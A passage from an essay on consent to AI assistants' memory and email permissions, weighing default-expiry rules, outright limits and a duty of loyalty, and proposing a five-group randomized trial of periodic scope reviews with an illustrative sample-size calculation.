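Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of silent users want the assistant to keep answering emails to the landlord, and that a missed letter about rent is five times as bad as an unwanted reply. The expected harm per person is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 if permission continues and 0.8 × 5 = 4 if it expires, so the emails should continue. Suppose also that half of silent users want the assistant to use evening notes in daytime email, and that an unwanted leak of a confidence is five times as bad as a slightly less informed email.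 The expected harm is then 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 if permission continues and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 if it expires, so that use should lapse. A single rule for the whole relationship would give the wrong result in one of these cases.

Outright limits protect even people who never read anything, so they are the best answer to Ben-Shahar and Schneider. They are easiest to justify where hardly anyone would knowingly agree, or where they forbid only a way of asking, such as pleading with someone who wants to leave. They are much harder to justify for the nightly conversations themselves, because a limit strict enough to help one person would take away another's main source of comfort.

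A duty of loyalty could cover conduct that none of the others does. Trustees and lawyers already owe such a duty to the people they act for. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed one for companies that hold people's data, which would forbid them to use the data or design their products against those people's interests. Under such a duty, Denise could object to how the provider won her attachment, even if every later question was fair. Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019) doubted that a similar proposal could work for large technology companies, whose directors also owe duties to shareholders and whose profits may depend on the practices that harm users. A court would also have to decide what Denise's interests are. If the court thought they were obvious, a loyal provider might conclude that it had to end the conversations for her good.

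A provider can combine these protections. It could keep evening notes separate by default, let the authority to send email expire after a warning, obey a ban on using confidences for ads, and ask Denise only about the conversations. She would then face one question instead of the four she might otherwise have faced. Existing evidence does not show how much that remaining question would help her.

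### A trial that could settle it

None of the experiments in this section tested scope reviews of an AI assistant. They show that people act differently when a payment lapses or a message arrives, but we have to guess how far that applies to an assistant people confide in. A trial of scope reviews could remove much of the guesswork.

The study should recruit adults who have recently switched on an assistant's memory and connected an account, so that researchers can observe any drift as it happens. An independent team would randomly assign them to five groups and contact them every six months.

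| Group | What people see | What happens if they don't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated notice | A message of the same length about, say, keyboard shortcuts | Nothing changes |
| Scope notice | A factual account of the assistant's present scope | Nothing changes |
| Review, continuing | The same account, with a choice about each part | Everything continues |
| Review, lapsing | The same account and choices | Private notes stop feeding other tasks; email goes back to drafts |
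| Protective default | The unrelated notice, with private notes kept separate from the first day | The notes stay separate |

Comparing the unrelated notice with the scope notice would separate the effect of the information from the effect of the interruption, which the gambling studies rarely managed to do. Comparing the scope notice with the continuing review would show whether asking for a decision helps. The two reviews differ only in what happens when a person doesn't answer. If the protective default did as well as either review, there would be little reason to ask people to decide.

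The main outcome should be whether the assistant's current scope differs from what the person wants after having time to think. After a year, and again at the end of the study, an interviewer who does not work for the provider would show each participant what the assistant stores and does, give them a week to think, and then ask what they want. Researchers should count the things that continued against people's wishes separately from the things people lost but wanted to keep, because otherwise a review that frightened people into giving up something useful would look like a success.

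Studies could measure harm by tracking loneliness, time spent with other people, distress when the assistant is unavailable, disclosures people regret, and emails that went wrong or were never sent. They should also record whether people grew tired of the reviews and keep following anyone who stopped using the assistant.

Suppose 30% of people in one group have a mismatch, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 25% in another. For the usual 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, each group needs about:

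n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250 people

Five groups would require 6,250 participants in total, or about 7,800 if one in five drops out. Using a stricter statistical threshold to account for several comparisons would require more. That is large for a psychology trial, but a company with millions of users would need only a small fraction of them.

The study should last at least eighteen months. Denise's drift took about half a year, and the newspaper's automatic renewals looked bad only after a year of looking good. Kirk and colleagues followed people for four weeks, a period that would have ended before Denise switched on her assistant's memory.

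Whether consent changes who is held responsible needs a separate experiment, because users cannot report whether a provider would treat them fairly after something went wrong. Researchers could give people who handle consumer complaints the same case, in which a provider's error led an assistant to tell an employer something a user had confided about a marriage. Half the files would also record that the user had agreed to the assistant's memory. If handlers awarded her less in those files, even though nothing she agreed to caused the error, her consent would have shifted blame onto her. Asking her would then have made her worse off in one respect, even if the main trial showed that it had helped her get the assistant she wanted.
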